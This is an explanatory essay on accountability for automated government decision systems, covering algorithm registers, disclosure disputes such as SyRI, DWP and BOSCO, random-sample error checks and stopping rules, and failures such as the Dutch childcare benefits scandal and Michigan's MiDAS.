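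Suppose an agency cuts care for 10,000 people, and 1,000 of the cuts are wrong. If 5% of those 1,000 people appeal and 80% of them win, the appeals correct 40 mistakes. If an official instead phones all 10,000 people for ten minutes each before the cut, the calls take about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year. If the calls uncover half the mistakes, they correct 500. At the same 80% success rate, 625 of the 1,000 people would have to appeal to correct as many.

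These rates are invented, but they show why an agency should not treat a low number of appeals as evidence that its decisions are right. Ms Dahl's letter keeps her 14 hours of care in place only if she replies by 20 May, so she would lose them if she were confused or in hospital and did not reply. The agency could instead continue the care until an official has spoken to her or to someone who looks after her.

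The right to appeal can still help people who never use it. The South African case included testimony from 79 people, and if the ruling stands, it will change the rules for millions. The 79 witnesses could testify about what had gone wrong because most of them knew, at least roughly, why the system had refused them.

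## Telling the public: registers, inventories and source code

Ms Dahl's letter explains why her own care went down, but she cannot tell from one case that nurses in one district record "washes without help" twice as often as nurses in the next. Finding a pattern like that requires comparing many cases, and most people who might make that comparison work outside the agency.

Suppose Rosa's agency publishes how often its model flags claims, by type of employer. The model flags 2% of claimants who work in offices and 9% of those who work in bakeries and restaurants, and reviewers find far fewer errors among the second group's flagged claims. No single claimant could notice this, but a bakers' trade association could, and it would probably know that small bakeries file their payroll late.

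Letters also go only to people the software has acted on, so the 20,000 households that qualify for the allowance but never claim it will not get one. A public list of the agency's systems would show a model for finding overpayments but no system for finding unclaimed money, and anyone could ask why. Britain's register does include such a tool. The energy department uses it to issue rebates on energy bills without anyone having to apply, according to the government blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

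A public list can also reveal systems that people didn't know existed. One British claimant wanted to know how the benefits department, DWP, had chosen the date each person's old benefit would end in the move to Universal Credit. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* describes how he had to go to a tribunal, which in 2026 directed DWP to state whether it held records of the code, its author and the selection criteria, most of which a register entry could have provided.

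### Who has to publish

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithmic systems a government uses, with a description of each. An inventory is similar but usually gives less detail about each system. The main schemes differ in whom they bind and what happens to an agency that publishes nothing.

| Scheme | Who publishes | When | Main exceptions | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency standard | Central departments, and agencies that deal with the public | From the pilot stage | Whatever freedom of information law exempts | A new tool may get no budget |
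| Dutch algorithm register | Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies | No fixed point | Each body decides | No legal penalty when the register opened in 2022 |
| EU database | Suppliers of listed high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | Before sale or use | Police, migration and border systems go into a closed section | A public body may not use an unregistered system |
| US inventories | Federal agencies, except defence and intelligence | Every year | National security | No set penalty |
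| Canadian assessments | Federal departments | Before a system goes live | National security | Whatever measures the Treasury Board chooses |

The British scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), became mandatory for departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a department to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions about people or deals with the public directly. Scoring and sorting count as significant influence, so a tool that flags claims needs a record even if an official decides every case. But the policy covers only tools that use "complex algorithms", so a department could argue that a scheme like Robodebt, whose central calculation was a division by 26, needs no record.

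The duty to publish a record is government policy, not a statutory requirement. In a written answer of February 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said the government enforces it through spending approval. A team that wants money for a tool must first commit to publishing a record. This does little to make departments publish records for tools they have already paid for. A separate instruction to digital teams, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, allows a plan to publish in place of a record.

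The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Public bodies will have to register their use of listed high-risk systems, with summaries of their impact assessments, and each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. But the exceptions are large. Only the European Commission and national supervisors will be able to read the full entries on policing, migration and border control, where the state's power over people is greatest. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which includes many benefit systems.

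The 2026 amendments delay entries to the database more than they reduce them. A supplier that decides its listed product is not high-risk must still register that decision. The Commission proposed dropping this duty in 2025, but the European Parliament and the national governments wanted to keep it. The grace period for existing public systems has a larger effect, because it could keep a welfare model that a city installs in 2027 out of the database for about three years.

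American agencies post their inventories under a 2022 statute and White House instructions. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. The agencies themselves classified 227 of these as affecting people's rights or safety. Canada had published a few dozen of its departments' impact assessments when it opened a federal register of more than 400 systems in November 2025. Most of the difference may be legitimate, because the assessment covers only systems used in decisions about people or businesses, but readers can now compare the two lists and ask why a particular system has no assessment.

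### How many agencies comply

*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that British public bodies had published 125 records by April 2026. It adds that departments met a target to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool they had themselves identified as in scope by March 2025. The target left out the agencies attached to departments. Murray told Parliament that no single reporting system counts all the AI tools in use across government. The share of those tools that the 125 records cover is therefore unknown.

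DWP published its first record on 10 February 2025, a year after the duty began. The record described a tool for matching medical evidence to claims for a sickness benefit. Twelve days earlier, someone had asked DWP for a list of the tools it planned to register. DWP refused because it intended to publish the records later, although it held no document with a timetable. In a *Decision notice* (2025), the ICO ordered DWP to release the names. The ICO pointed out that some of the tools were already in use or close to going out to tender, and that the request was only for the names, not the records.

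Where publication is voluntary, few bodies publish. In June 2026 the British register's website, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed 37 organisations. Nine were local councils, of which England alone has more than 300. Two were police forces. The science and technology department (DSIT) confirmed in its *Response* to an information request that police forces are outside the duty to publish because policing is independent of government. Some of the missing bodies may use nothing that belongs on the register, but a reader cannot tell them apart from those that do and have not published a record.

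The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) tried to tell them apart. For a 2026 report, it chose 23 federal agencies with legal authority, under 64 statutes in total, to let computers make decisions. In October 2025 its staff searched the agencies' websites, as a member of the public might, for any statement that an agency used automated decision-making. They also looked for outside evidence, such as press articles and independent reviews.

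Four agencies disclosed that they used it: the tax office, Services Australia (which pays benefits), the veterans' department and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. Two others probably used it without saying so. The OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 17 used it. The report's agency-by-agency results show outside evidence of use at three agencies that had not disclosed it, rather than two, which would leave 16 unknown, a minor discrepancy.

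Some of the 17 agencies may have nothing to disclose, because legal authority to automate does not prove that an agency does so, and the OAIC did not ask them whether they did. The result is still poor, because an agency that does not automate could say so in one sentence. One of the probable users had a statement on its website about not using AI in decisions without human oversight. The OAIC learned from a document accompanying the agency's regulations that its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement covered only AI, and a fee calculator is not AI, so the OAIC wants agencies to disclose every kind of automation, down to simple calculators.

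None of the 23 agencies had published a policy on automated decisions, and none of the four that disclosed their use explained clearly how it worked. The health department is also responsible for the aged care algorithm, and a year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the public explanation of that algorithm inadequate. Counting the agencies that disclose something therefore overstates how much the public has learned.

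Under Australia's Freedom of Information Act, an agency must not disadvantage someone through an unpublished rule if that person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing the rule. The OAIC considers rules for automated decisions to be among those that agencies must publish. If the courts agree, an agency that hides such a rule could be unable to apply it to some people, which would be a more serious consequence than a poor review result. The OAIC's own guidelines did not mention automation at the time of its review, but it has promised to add it.

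Australian agencies must also publish statements about their use of AI. Researchers found many of these hard to locate or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). An Australian National University project, described in ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*, saves and compares successive versions, so readers can see when an agency quietly removes a promise, even from a weak statement. Universities and campaign groups also compile their own registers, which GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) lists beside the official ones.

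### What an entry leaves out

A register entry can be complete according to its template and still leave important questions unanswered. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines an unnamed Dutch city's register entry for Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and gives caseworkers a recommendation. The researchers worked with four people from the city, two from municipal ombudsmen's offices and two from civil society organisations, and asked most of them to draw a map of the system and mark what was missing.

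The entry listed "yes" for whether the city had carried out a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment, but gave no details of who took part, when, what they found or which version of the software they had looked at. The city let the researchers read the rights assessment. Where it asked for the measures of error the city used, staff had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". So the city did not count errors, and readers could not have learned this from the entry.

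The register also emphasises that Avola decides nothing and that the caseworker has the final say. One participant objected that the entry could not show the conditions under which caseworkers use that power, such as whether they have time to disagree or must justify each disagreement to colleagues who check quality. De Troya and colleagues call the assurance comforting but shaky. They did not observe any caseworkers and found no one whom Avola had wrongly refused, so the assurance may be true, but the entry gives no evidence either way.

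An agency could supply some evidence in two sentences: "Officials spend 12 minutes on average on each recommended refusal. Last year we re-examined 500 refusals they had upheld and found 37 wrong." An agency that tested its reviewers as it should would already have these figures. A template with a box for them would quickly show which agencies had never tested their reviewers.

Deciding whom the entry is for is harder. The ombudsmen's staff cared about what happens to a citizen and contributed least to the maps, and one of them said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The civil society staff wanted technical detail and doubted that ordinary citizens would ever file the information request that the entry mentions. Rotterdam's auditors could not work out whom their own city's register was meant to inform. One entry probably can't serve everyone, but a plain summary with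 the full assessments attached would serve both groups better than a "yes".

With only eight people and one entry, the study cannot show how typical these gaps are. The researchers also cite evidence that filling in a register helps an agency even if nobody reads it, because the agency has to find out what software it has and who is responsible for it.

### Whether publication helps cheats

Governments most often defend secrecy about fraud detection by arguing that cheats would adapt. The Dutch state made this argument for SyRI, which authorities used in selected neighbourhoods to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, by combining up to 17 categories of personal data from different agencies. The law required authorities to announce each project in the official gazette, but nobody had to tell the people the software flagged.

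Civil society groups sued over SyRI. The state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators because citizens could then adjust their behaviour, and it did not give the judges enough information to check its account of the system. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government did not appeal.

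The state lost because nobody outside it, including the judges, could check whether the system was fair. The court did not order the state to publish the model, nor did it find that cheats would never adapt. The state would have had a better case if it had let an independent inspector examine the model, though the court also objected to how much data the law allowed the authorities to combine.

DWP has had more success with the same argument. In 2022 Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch asked DWP for its data protection assessments of profiling and AI in fraud detection. DWP refused, later released redacted copies of the five documents, and disclosed more during the hearing. In March 2026, nearly four years after the request, the First-tier Tribunal upheld the remaining redactions in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026).

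The evidence discussed in public was weak. DWP's witness cited two gangs convicted of large frauds, one of which used stolen identities. The other claimed £53.9 million with fake documents, reapplying after each refusal until a claim succeeded. The tribunal noted that nobody had suggested either gang knew anything about how DWP processed data. It gave DWP's opinion no significant weight, and relied partly on the common-sense point that a thief prefers a street without cameras. It also heard evidence in private, which may have been stronger.

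The ruling gives less support to secrecy about selection criteria than its outcome suggests. The tribunal found that most of the hidden passages had little to do with automated decisions or bias. Many dealt with cyber security, staff, team operations and the details of data sharing, which there are good reasons to keep secret. Most of the document about the model for Universal Credit advances is now public.

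DWP's own conduct shows that it once withheld too much about its Universal Credit advances model. It released an analysis of whether the model treated groups fairly, but blacked out the results by age, nationality and disability. Officials said this was to stop people gaming the system, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In July 2025 the department published a new analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which included results by age, nationality and reported illness, and kept the model running. It would hardly have done so if those figures were a serious help to fraudsters.

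Secrecy can also make people suspect an agency unfairly. The campaign group Foxglove forced DWP to disclose information about another algorithm, and reports in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that it found no sign that the algorithm unfairly targeted disabled people. DWP could have avoided this suspicion by publishing the information first.

### Trade secrets and the source code of BOSCO

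Suppliers worry instead that competitors will copy their work. The British policy warns departments against applying the exemption for this concern broadly. It argues that companies selling software for decisions about the public should be comfortable with publication, and that departments should make this clear when they invite bids. A supplier who knows the terms beforehand can set its price accordingly or decline to bid. An agency that waits until the contract is signed has to negotiate over each page it wants to publish.

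In Spain the dispute reached the Supreme Court. BOSCO is a government program that tells electricity companies whether an applicant is legally entitled to a discount for vulnerable households. Civio, an investigative journalism foundation, found that BOSCO rejected some eligible applicants, including some widowed pensioners. In 2018 Civio asked for BOSCO's source code, the text of the program. The government refused, and lower courts accepted its arguments that the code was intellectual property and that publishing it would endanger security.

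In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. The judges held that intellectual property does not automatically outweigh the public's right to information, particularly when a public body uses software to decide on a social benefit. They also thought that outside scrutiny could make a program more secure by exposing its weaknesses.

The concern that publishing source code helps people game the system barely applies to BOSCO. The conditions for the discount are already published in law, and an applicant who changes their circumstances to meet them becomes eligible. Seeing how the program compares income with a limit doesn't help someone lie about their income. The code does show whether the program follows the law. A description of BOSCO would have told Civio what officials believed the program did, and they may well have wrongly believed that it accepted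 widowed pensioners.

Source code reveals less about a model that has learned from data. The program that trains such a model may be a few standard lines, while the model's behaviour depends on the numbers it learned from past cases. Those cases contain personal information that an agency cannot publish. Outsiders can learn more from test results than from the code.

A supplier may still have a fair claim to keep part of its product secret. A company that sells one case-management product to twenty governments could lose business if a rival copied all of it. The agency can ask the supplier to separate the part that applies the law, which should be public, from the screens and databases around it.

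### What to publish, and what to show only to experts

Publishing a detail helps a cheat if it is new to them and they can easily change the data the software uses without becoming eligible. Suppose Rosa's agency flags anyone with an unexplained bank deposit above 1,000 crowns and also checks 2% of claims at random. Someone hiding wages of 3,000 crowns a month who learns the limit can take them in four payments of 750, which cuts the chance of a check from near certainty to 2%. If the agency reveals only that it looks at bank deposits, the cheat learns much less, and anyone determined to hide wages has probably already thought of being paid in cash.

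| Detail | Use to a cheat | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists, its purpose, legal basis and owner | Almost none | Everyone |
| Rules that decide who is entitled | None, since people may lawfully rely on them | Everyone, with the code |
| Number of flags, precision and effects on people with correct claims | None | Everyone |
| Error rates by age, sex or nationality | Slight, mainly to gangs that choose whose identity to steal | Everyone |
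| General kinds of data, such as payroll or bank records | Slight | Everyone |
| Exact limits and weights used to select cases for checks | Considerable | Independent experts, in confidence |
| Gaps in data matching and security arrangements | Considerable | Independent experts, in confidence |

Much of the information DWP withholds about Universal Credit reviews belongs in the upper rows. Big Brother Watch complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department will not explain how or why it flags people. A post on a forum for welfare advisers, *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, takes its title from the only words DWP left unredacted in its answer to one question in an impact assessment. The exact selection rules may deserve protection, but the department could still publish the kinds of data it uses and the results for each group, as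 it has for advances.

Confidential access suits the last two rows because errors there hurt honest people whom the agency cannot fully inform. For it to work, a regulator, auditor or court has to choose the expert, rather than the agency. The expert needs the model and the data as well as the paperwork, and must be free to publish the conclusions, including unfavourable ones. The tribunal in Hurfurt's case read the documents in full, and its finding that the hidden passages contain little about bias is more reliable than DWP's word. But its three members were judging what to release and did not test the software. An agency can also publish most of its old selection rules once it has replaced them, because they are then much less useful to a cheat.

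People need to know the rules that decide what they are entitled to so that they can claim, plan and object, which means confidential access to those rules is not enough. The Robodebt inquiry recommended making business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An outsider can test whether an agency has done so by applying the published rules to the answers from one person's assessment and comparing the result with the one the agency sent. In October 2026 the Ombudsman was not yet sure that Australia's aged care funding algorithm would pass this test.

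## Finding out that the system is wrong

An outsider with the published rules can recalculate one person's funding, but this uncovers few mistakes. More are found when someone appeals, a member of staff objects or a reporter obtains a document, sometimes years after the first wrong decision. Each of these channels misses some faults.

| Channel | Faults it can expose | What it misses | Time taken in one case |
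|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | A wrong result that one person can disprove | People who do not appeal | Robodebt: 32 months from a tribunal ruling against averaging until the practice ended |
| Complaints | Baffling letters, unanswered calls, results that make no sense | Harm that people blame on themselves | Australian aged care: seven months to a priority route for motor neurone disease |
| Staff dissent | Legal doubts and faults in the rules | What happens to people after the file closes | Dutch childcare benefit: three years until a lawyer's memo became public |
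| Internal monitoring | Patterns in recorded results | Anything the agency does not record | Universal Credit advances: three years until DWP published results by age and nationality |
| Auditors | Weak controls and staffing across a scheme | Schemes outside the audit plan | HMRC's travel match: a report in the year after the rollout |
| Ombudsmen | The same mistake in many complaints | People who never complain | Dutch childcare benefit: three years from stopped payments to a report |
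| Freedom of information | Documents the agency finds and releases | Files that nobody searches | DWP's fraud assessments: nearly four years |
| Journalists | Links between cases, and leaked documents | Faults without willing witnesses | Dutch childcare benefit: four years from stopped payments to national coverage |
| Courts | Unlawful rules | Lawful mistakes, and cases nobody can afford to bring | South Africa's grant: nearly three years to a ruling, which an appeal has suspended |

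These are all cases that somebody eventually exposed, so they probably make discovery look quicker than it usually is.

### Why appeals mislead

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. Appeals come from 5% of the people wrongly refused and 1% of the rest. The tribunal receives 140 appeals, 50 from people with a good case and 90 from people without one. Even if the tribunal decides every appeal correctly, the agency learns of only 50 of the 1,000 errors.

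The agency could report that it loses 36% of appeals, which makes its decisions look much worse than they are. It could also report that tribunals have overturned only 0.5% of its refusals, which makes its error rate look twenty times lower than it is. Trends are also unreliable. If clearer letters lead 10% of wrongly refused people to appeal, the agency's lost appeals double to 100 while its errors stay at 1,000. A bonus for losing fewer appeals would therefore give a manager a reason to make the letters less clear.

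An agency cannot estimate its error rate from successful appeals, but it can use them to find other errors. If 30 of 50 successful appeals involve an employer who filed payroll late, the agency should search the other refusals for the same fault.

### Checking a random sample

If the agency instead draws 300 of the 10,000 refusals at random and decides them again, it will find about 30 errors and can estimate its error rate at 10%, give or take 3.4 percentage points. The margin comes from the standard formula 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the error rate found and *n* is the number of cases drawn. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

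The agency must draw the cases it rechecks from a complete list of claims, including those the software closed because someone missed a deadline. These are easy to leave out and may contain the most errors. A computer should pick the cases, since staff tend to avoid thick files. The person who decides each case again should not have worked on it before, and should telephone the claimant or the employer where the file is unclear, because rereading a wrong payroll record won't reveal the error. The agency must also sample approved claims, or it will miss mistakes that cost the treasury money.

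Some people will not answer. Suppose the agency reaches 240 of the 300 and finds 24 errors. The error rate is 10% among those it reached, but across the whole sample it could be anything from 8%, if none of the other 60 people was wrongly refused, to 28%, if all of them were. The agency should publish that range and send someone to visit the people who did not answer, because people who do not answer letters are also the most likely to have lost a benefit for not answering one.

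Small groups need their own samples. If one refusal in ten concerns a foreign national, a random sample of 300 refusals will include about 30 from that group, and the group's margin of error will be nearly 11 points. Drawing 300 refusals from each group solves this, as long as the agency weights the results by group size when it combines them.

### Who may stop the system

A regular re-check, like a pilot, needs a stopping rule that the agency sets beforehand. Suppose Rosa's agency has promised that no more than 5% of its refusals will be wrong, and re-checks 300 of them a month. If the true error rate is 5%, it will find about 15 errors in an average month, and 23 or more by chance in about 3% of months. The agency could give a team two weeks to find the cause if a month's sample has 23 errors or more, and stop the software from refusing claims if it has 27 or more. A month's sample would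 reach 27 about three times in four if the true rate were 10%, but less than once in 200 months if it were 5%.

Monthly samples are slow to reveal problems, so the agency also needs daily warnings, such as a sudden jump in flags from one data source or a fall in the share of people who reply to letters. A single eviction or hospital admission linked to a stopped payment should trigger a review.

Someone has to be able to stop the software on the day a warning arrives. This should be a named official outside the project, with a deputy for holidays, who can act without asking permission. The operations manager is a poor choice if they are also responsible for meeting the savings target. Restarting the software should require approval from someone more senior. Payments should continue while it is off, or the official will hesitate to stop it.

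Shutting down a faulty system can also disrupt the work that relied on it. In 2020 the Dutch tax authority shut down FSV, a database in which it had listed people it suspected of fraud, often on thin evidence. The country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later wrote that the use of reports about possible tax evasion had almost come to a halt. An agency therefore needs to have a manual procedure ready in case it has to stop using the software.

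### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. During the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority ran this benefit. From 2013 it used a model trained on applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, lists low income as another factor and notes that the government had presented the scoring as an objective replacement for officials' judgement. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who examined the files were not told why an application had received its score.

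The model chose whom to check, but the worst harm came from the rules that applied afterwards. Suppose a parent had €12,000 of childcare costs in a year, received €9,600 and owed €2,400 herself. If she could document only €2,200 of her share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole €9,600. Under a proportionate rule, she would have repaid about €160. Officials also treated small mistakes as fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2024), and targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background. A separate anti-fraud team pursued whole childminding agencies, and in 2014 it stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven.

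Those families appealed with the help of a lawyer, Eva González Pérez. But until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court interpreted the law as requiring full repayment. Tax officials had also kept relevant documents out of some court files. A judge looking at one family's case and a rule that seemed clear had little reason to suspect a pattern.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, wrote a memo advising that it had treated the Eindhoven parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and the public learned of it only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman called the treatment of the same families disproportionately harsh and recommended an apology and compensation. An ombudsman cannot order either. The Ombudsman's report also concerned a single childminding agency, so officials could treat the affair as one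 operation that had gone wrong. The first compensation came at the end of 2019. By then RTL and the newspaper *Trouw* had been publishing internal documents for more than a year, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had kept asking questions despite getting incomplete answers.

The warnings were specific and mostly right, but none included a count of the families affected. A random re-check of 300 reclaimed benefits in 2014 would probably have shown how many families had lost a year's money over a missing receipt, but nobody was required to do one.

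Successive official inquiries widened the blame. In November 2019 a committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner found "institutional bias" in the Eindhoven case. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. The report of a longer parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and Law* (2024), found that all three branches of the state had failed and warned that such failures could happen again.

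#### A vault of 64 million files

These inquiries did not cover all of the tax authority's files. *Update Datakluis* (2026), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament, disclosed that the authority held a closed archive of at least 64 million unsorted files, known as the data vault. Nobody had searched it for the parliamentary inquiries. Welingelichte Kringen's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* reports that one employee knew of the archive in 2022, when officials were still collecting documents for the inquiry that ended in 2024. Palmen, by then the junior minister in charge of redress, heard of it in late July 2025, and parliament in April 2026. The government regrets the delay and denies intending to withhold information, and an independent investigation is under way.

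Two citizens had asked whether they were on the tax authority's blacklists. On 30 September 2026 the country's highest administrative court ruled that the minister's answer was defective, partly because he had not searched the data vault (Raad van State, *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek*, 2026). The first documents about the vault came out on 4 December (Ministerie van Financiën, *Openbaarmaking van documenten over de datakluis*, 2026). People with a right to documents can get only what the agency finds, so an inquiry has good reason to ask for a list of every archive before it asks for any file.

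The tax authority also has not finished repairing its own procedures. In November 2026 the data protection authority found that the tax authority had failed 10 of 12 checks, according to Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). The tax authority could not show that people were meaningfully involved in decisions made with algorithms, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection. It expects full compliance to take several more years.

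#### Redress in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Officials made a quick check of each application and later a full assessment, when they had more information and more time to hear the parent's account. In the full assessment they recognised about 14,740 parents whom they had not recognised in the quick check, a third of all recognised victims. Only 2,827 objections concerned the quick check. Parents had less reason to object because they knew a fuller assessment was coming, but a ministry that relied on objections would have missed most of these people.

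Recognised parents receive at least €30,000 each, and the total budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had also claimed for further damage, and the government wants to settle those claims by the end of 2027. Most parents chose a foundation that interviews each family. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* reports that State Secretary Palmen has told the foundation to process 675 files a month, up from 300. In October, members of parliament pressed her for concrete steps, and the government looked likely to miss its deadline, according to Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*.

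### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used the MiDAS system to find fraud and, in many cases, to decide that it had occurred. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the software could spread that pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly income. MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as an admission. The penalty was four times the disputed sum. Many people first learned of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refund, after the time to appeal had passed.

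Lawyers, local reporters and a federal lawsuit brought this to light, and the agency stopped the fully automatic findings in August 2015. A later review of about 22,000 findings that no official had checked found that 93% of them were wrong. The Contrarian cites this figure, along with the $20 million that the state paid to people it had accused. A larger review in 2017 covered about 40,000 such findings and found that 85% were wrong. The error rate was much lower among the roughly 22,600 cases in which staff had played some part, but 44% of those were still false accusations.

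These error rates are reliable because the agency reopened the cases whether or not anyone had appealed. It could have learned much the same by reopening 300 of them in the first month.

### When someone already knew

The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Recognising and Responding to Early Warning Signs in Public Sector Bodies* (2025) examines how public bodies can notice problems earlier. One of its cases is Horizon, the faulty accounting software whose data the Post Office used to prosecute its own branch managers. In the foreword, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Public sector bodies must learn lessons to avert major failures*, the committee's chair, Doug Chalmers, blames a failure to act on concerns, learn from similar incidents and share emerging risks. He titled a 2025 post *When something goes wrong, it is often the case that 'someone knew'*.

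Markson (2025) reports in *Public sector leaders must advocate for ‘speak-up’ culture* that the committee considers leadership the most important factor and wants leaders to encourage staff to speak up. The committee also offers 20 points for reflection, which are not binding.

An inquiry into a disaster will nearly always find someone who predicted it, because in a large agency someone objects to almost every project, but it does not count the objections that turned out to be wrong. A manager who receives forty warnings a year cannot stop forty systems, and telling her to listen harder will not help her choose which to stop. She can, however, work out what evidence each warning would predict if it were true, and send someone to look for it. Palmen's memo, for example, concerned a few hundred identifiable families, and an independent lawyer could have read a sample of their files within weeks.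 If the manager decides not to look, she should write down why, so that an auditor can find the reason later.

The committee's successor, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, is now considering in its first review whether ombudsmen should investigate systemic problems before they escalate (*Ombudsman Review*). The ombudsmen for Northern Ireland and Wales can already open investigations on their own initiative, and the commission's evidence suggests that this has uncovered bad administration affecting people who could not complain. The commission is also concerned that such investigations could divert staff from individual complaints. Its final report is due in February 2027.

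The case for letting an ombudsman investigate without a complaint is strong for automated systems, since people often cannot tell that software made the mistake. But this power alone would not be enough. The Dutch ombudsman's 2017 report was right about the families it covered, but it took figures from inside the tax authority to show that there were thousands more. The ombudsman should also be able to demand a random sample of decisions.

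### Putting it right

The agency's first job is to stop adding to the harm. It suspends the faulty step and stops collecting the debts that step created, because a family repaying money it never owed keeps losing money every month.

Then it has to find the people affected. The Dutch government asked parents to come forward by the end of 2023, which left out anyone who had moved away, died or stopped opening letters from the tax authority. It has taken a more active approach to some old tax checks. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the tax authority found 14 spreadsheets used to select people partly by nationality. It is now reviewing the returns itself to check whether it had legitimate grounds for choosing each one, and it can reverse the effects where it did not.

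An agency that understands the fault can narrow the search. At 40 minutes a file, re-examining all 10,000 refusals in the example above would take one person about four working years. If 1,500 of them involve late payroll data, and those include 800 of the 1,000 errors, that person can find and correct most of the errors in about seven months. The agency can then check a random sample of the remaining 8,500 to decide whether to review the rest.

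Compensating people quickly means measuring their losses less accurately. Under the Dutch scheme, a parent receives the sum she lost, a further 25% of it for material damage, and €500 for every half-year that the trouble lasted. Suppose the tax authority wrongly reclaimed €9,600 in 2014 and the final decision came ten years later. She would be owed €22,000 before interest, which the guaranteed minimum raises to €30,000. About 61% of recognised parents received only that minimum. Parents with heavier losses can claim more, but the committee that assessed actual damage would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The government is therefore steering most of them towards standard amounts and settlements.

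The generous compensation has also been disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*. Officials had accepted many parents as victims because the tax authority apparently stopped their benefit without writing to them first. Records of those letters were later found, and *NRC*'s sources say that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 recognised parents were not victims. Palmen calls the account incorrect and incomplete. In her July letter she says that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded, and that many parents qualify on several grounds. She will not reassess everyone, because the state promised recognised parents certainty.

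She is right to keep that promise, but she could still invite 300 randomly chosen parents to a voluntary reassessment, on the condition that nobody has to repay anything. If most agreed, the ministry could estimate the share of mistaken payments to within about six percentage points. Some files would remain arguable, and the ministry could report those separately. Without this reassessment, the public has only a newspaper's estimate from seven sources and a minister's denial, and the next redress scheme will have no better figures.

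Correcting the model is usually easier than correcting the definition of the problem. The Dutch government could have removed nationality from the risk score and still ruined parents over a missing €200, because the all-or-nothing rule would have applied to whomever the new score picked. Officials had defined the problem as fraud by parents. A better definition would have been that the state paid large advances to families who had to predict their hours and income and prove every payment afterwards. That definition suggests a different remedy, which is to pay most of the cost directly to childcare providers. The coalition agreement of December 2021 adopted this remedy, but later governments have postponed it.
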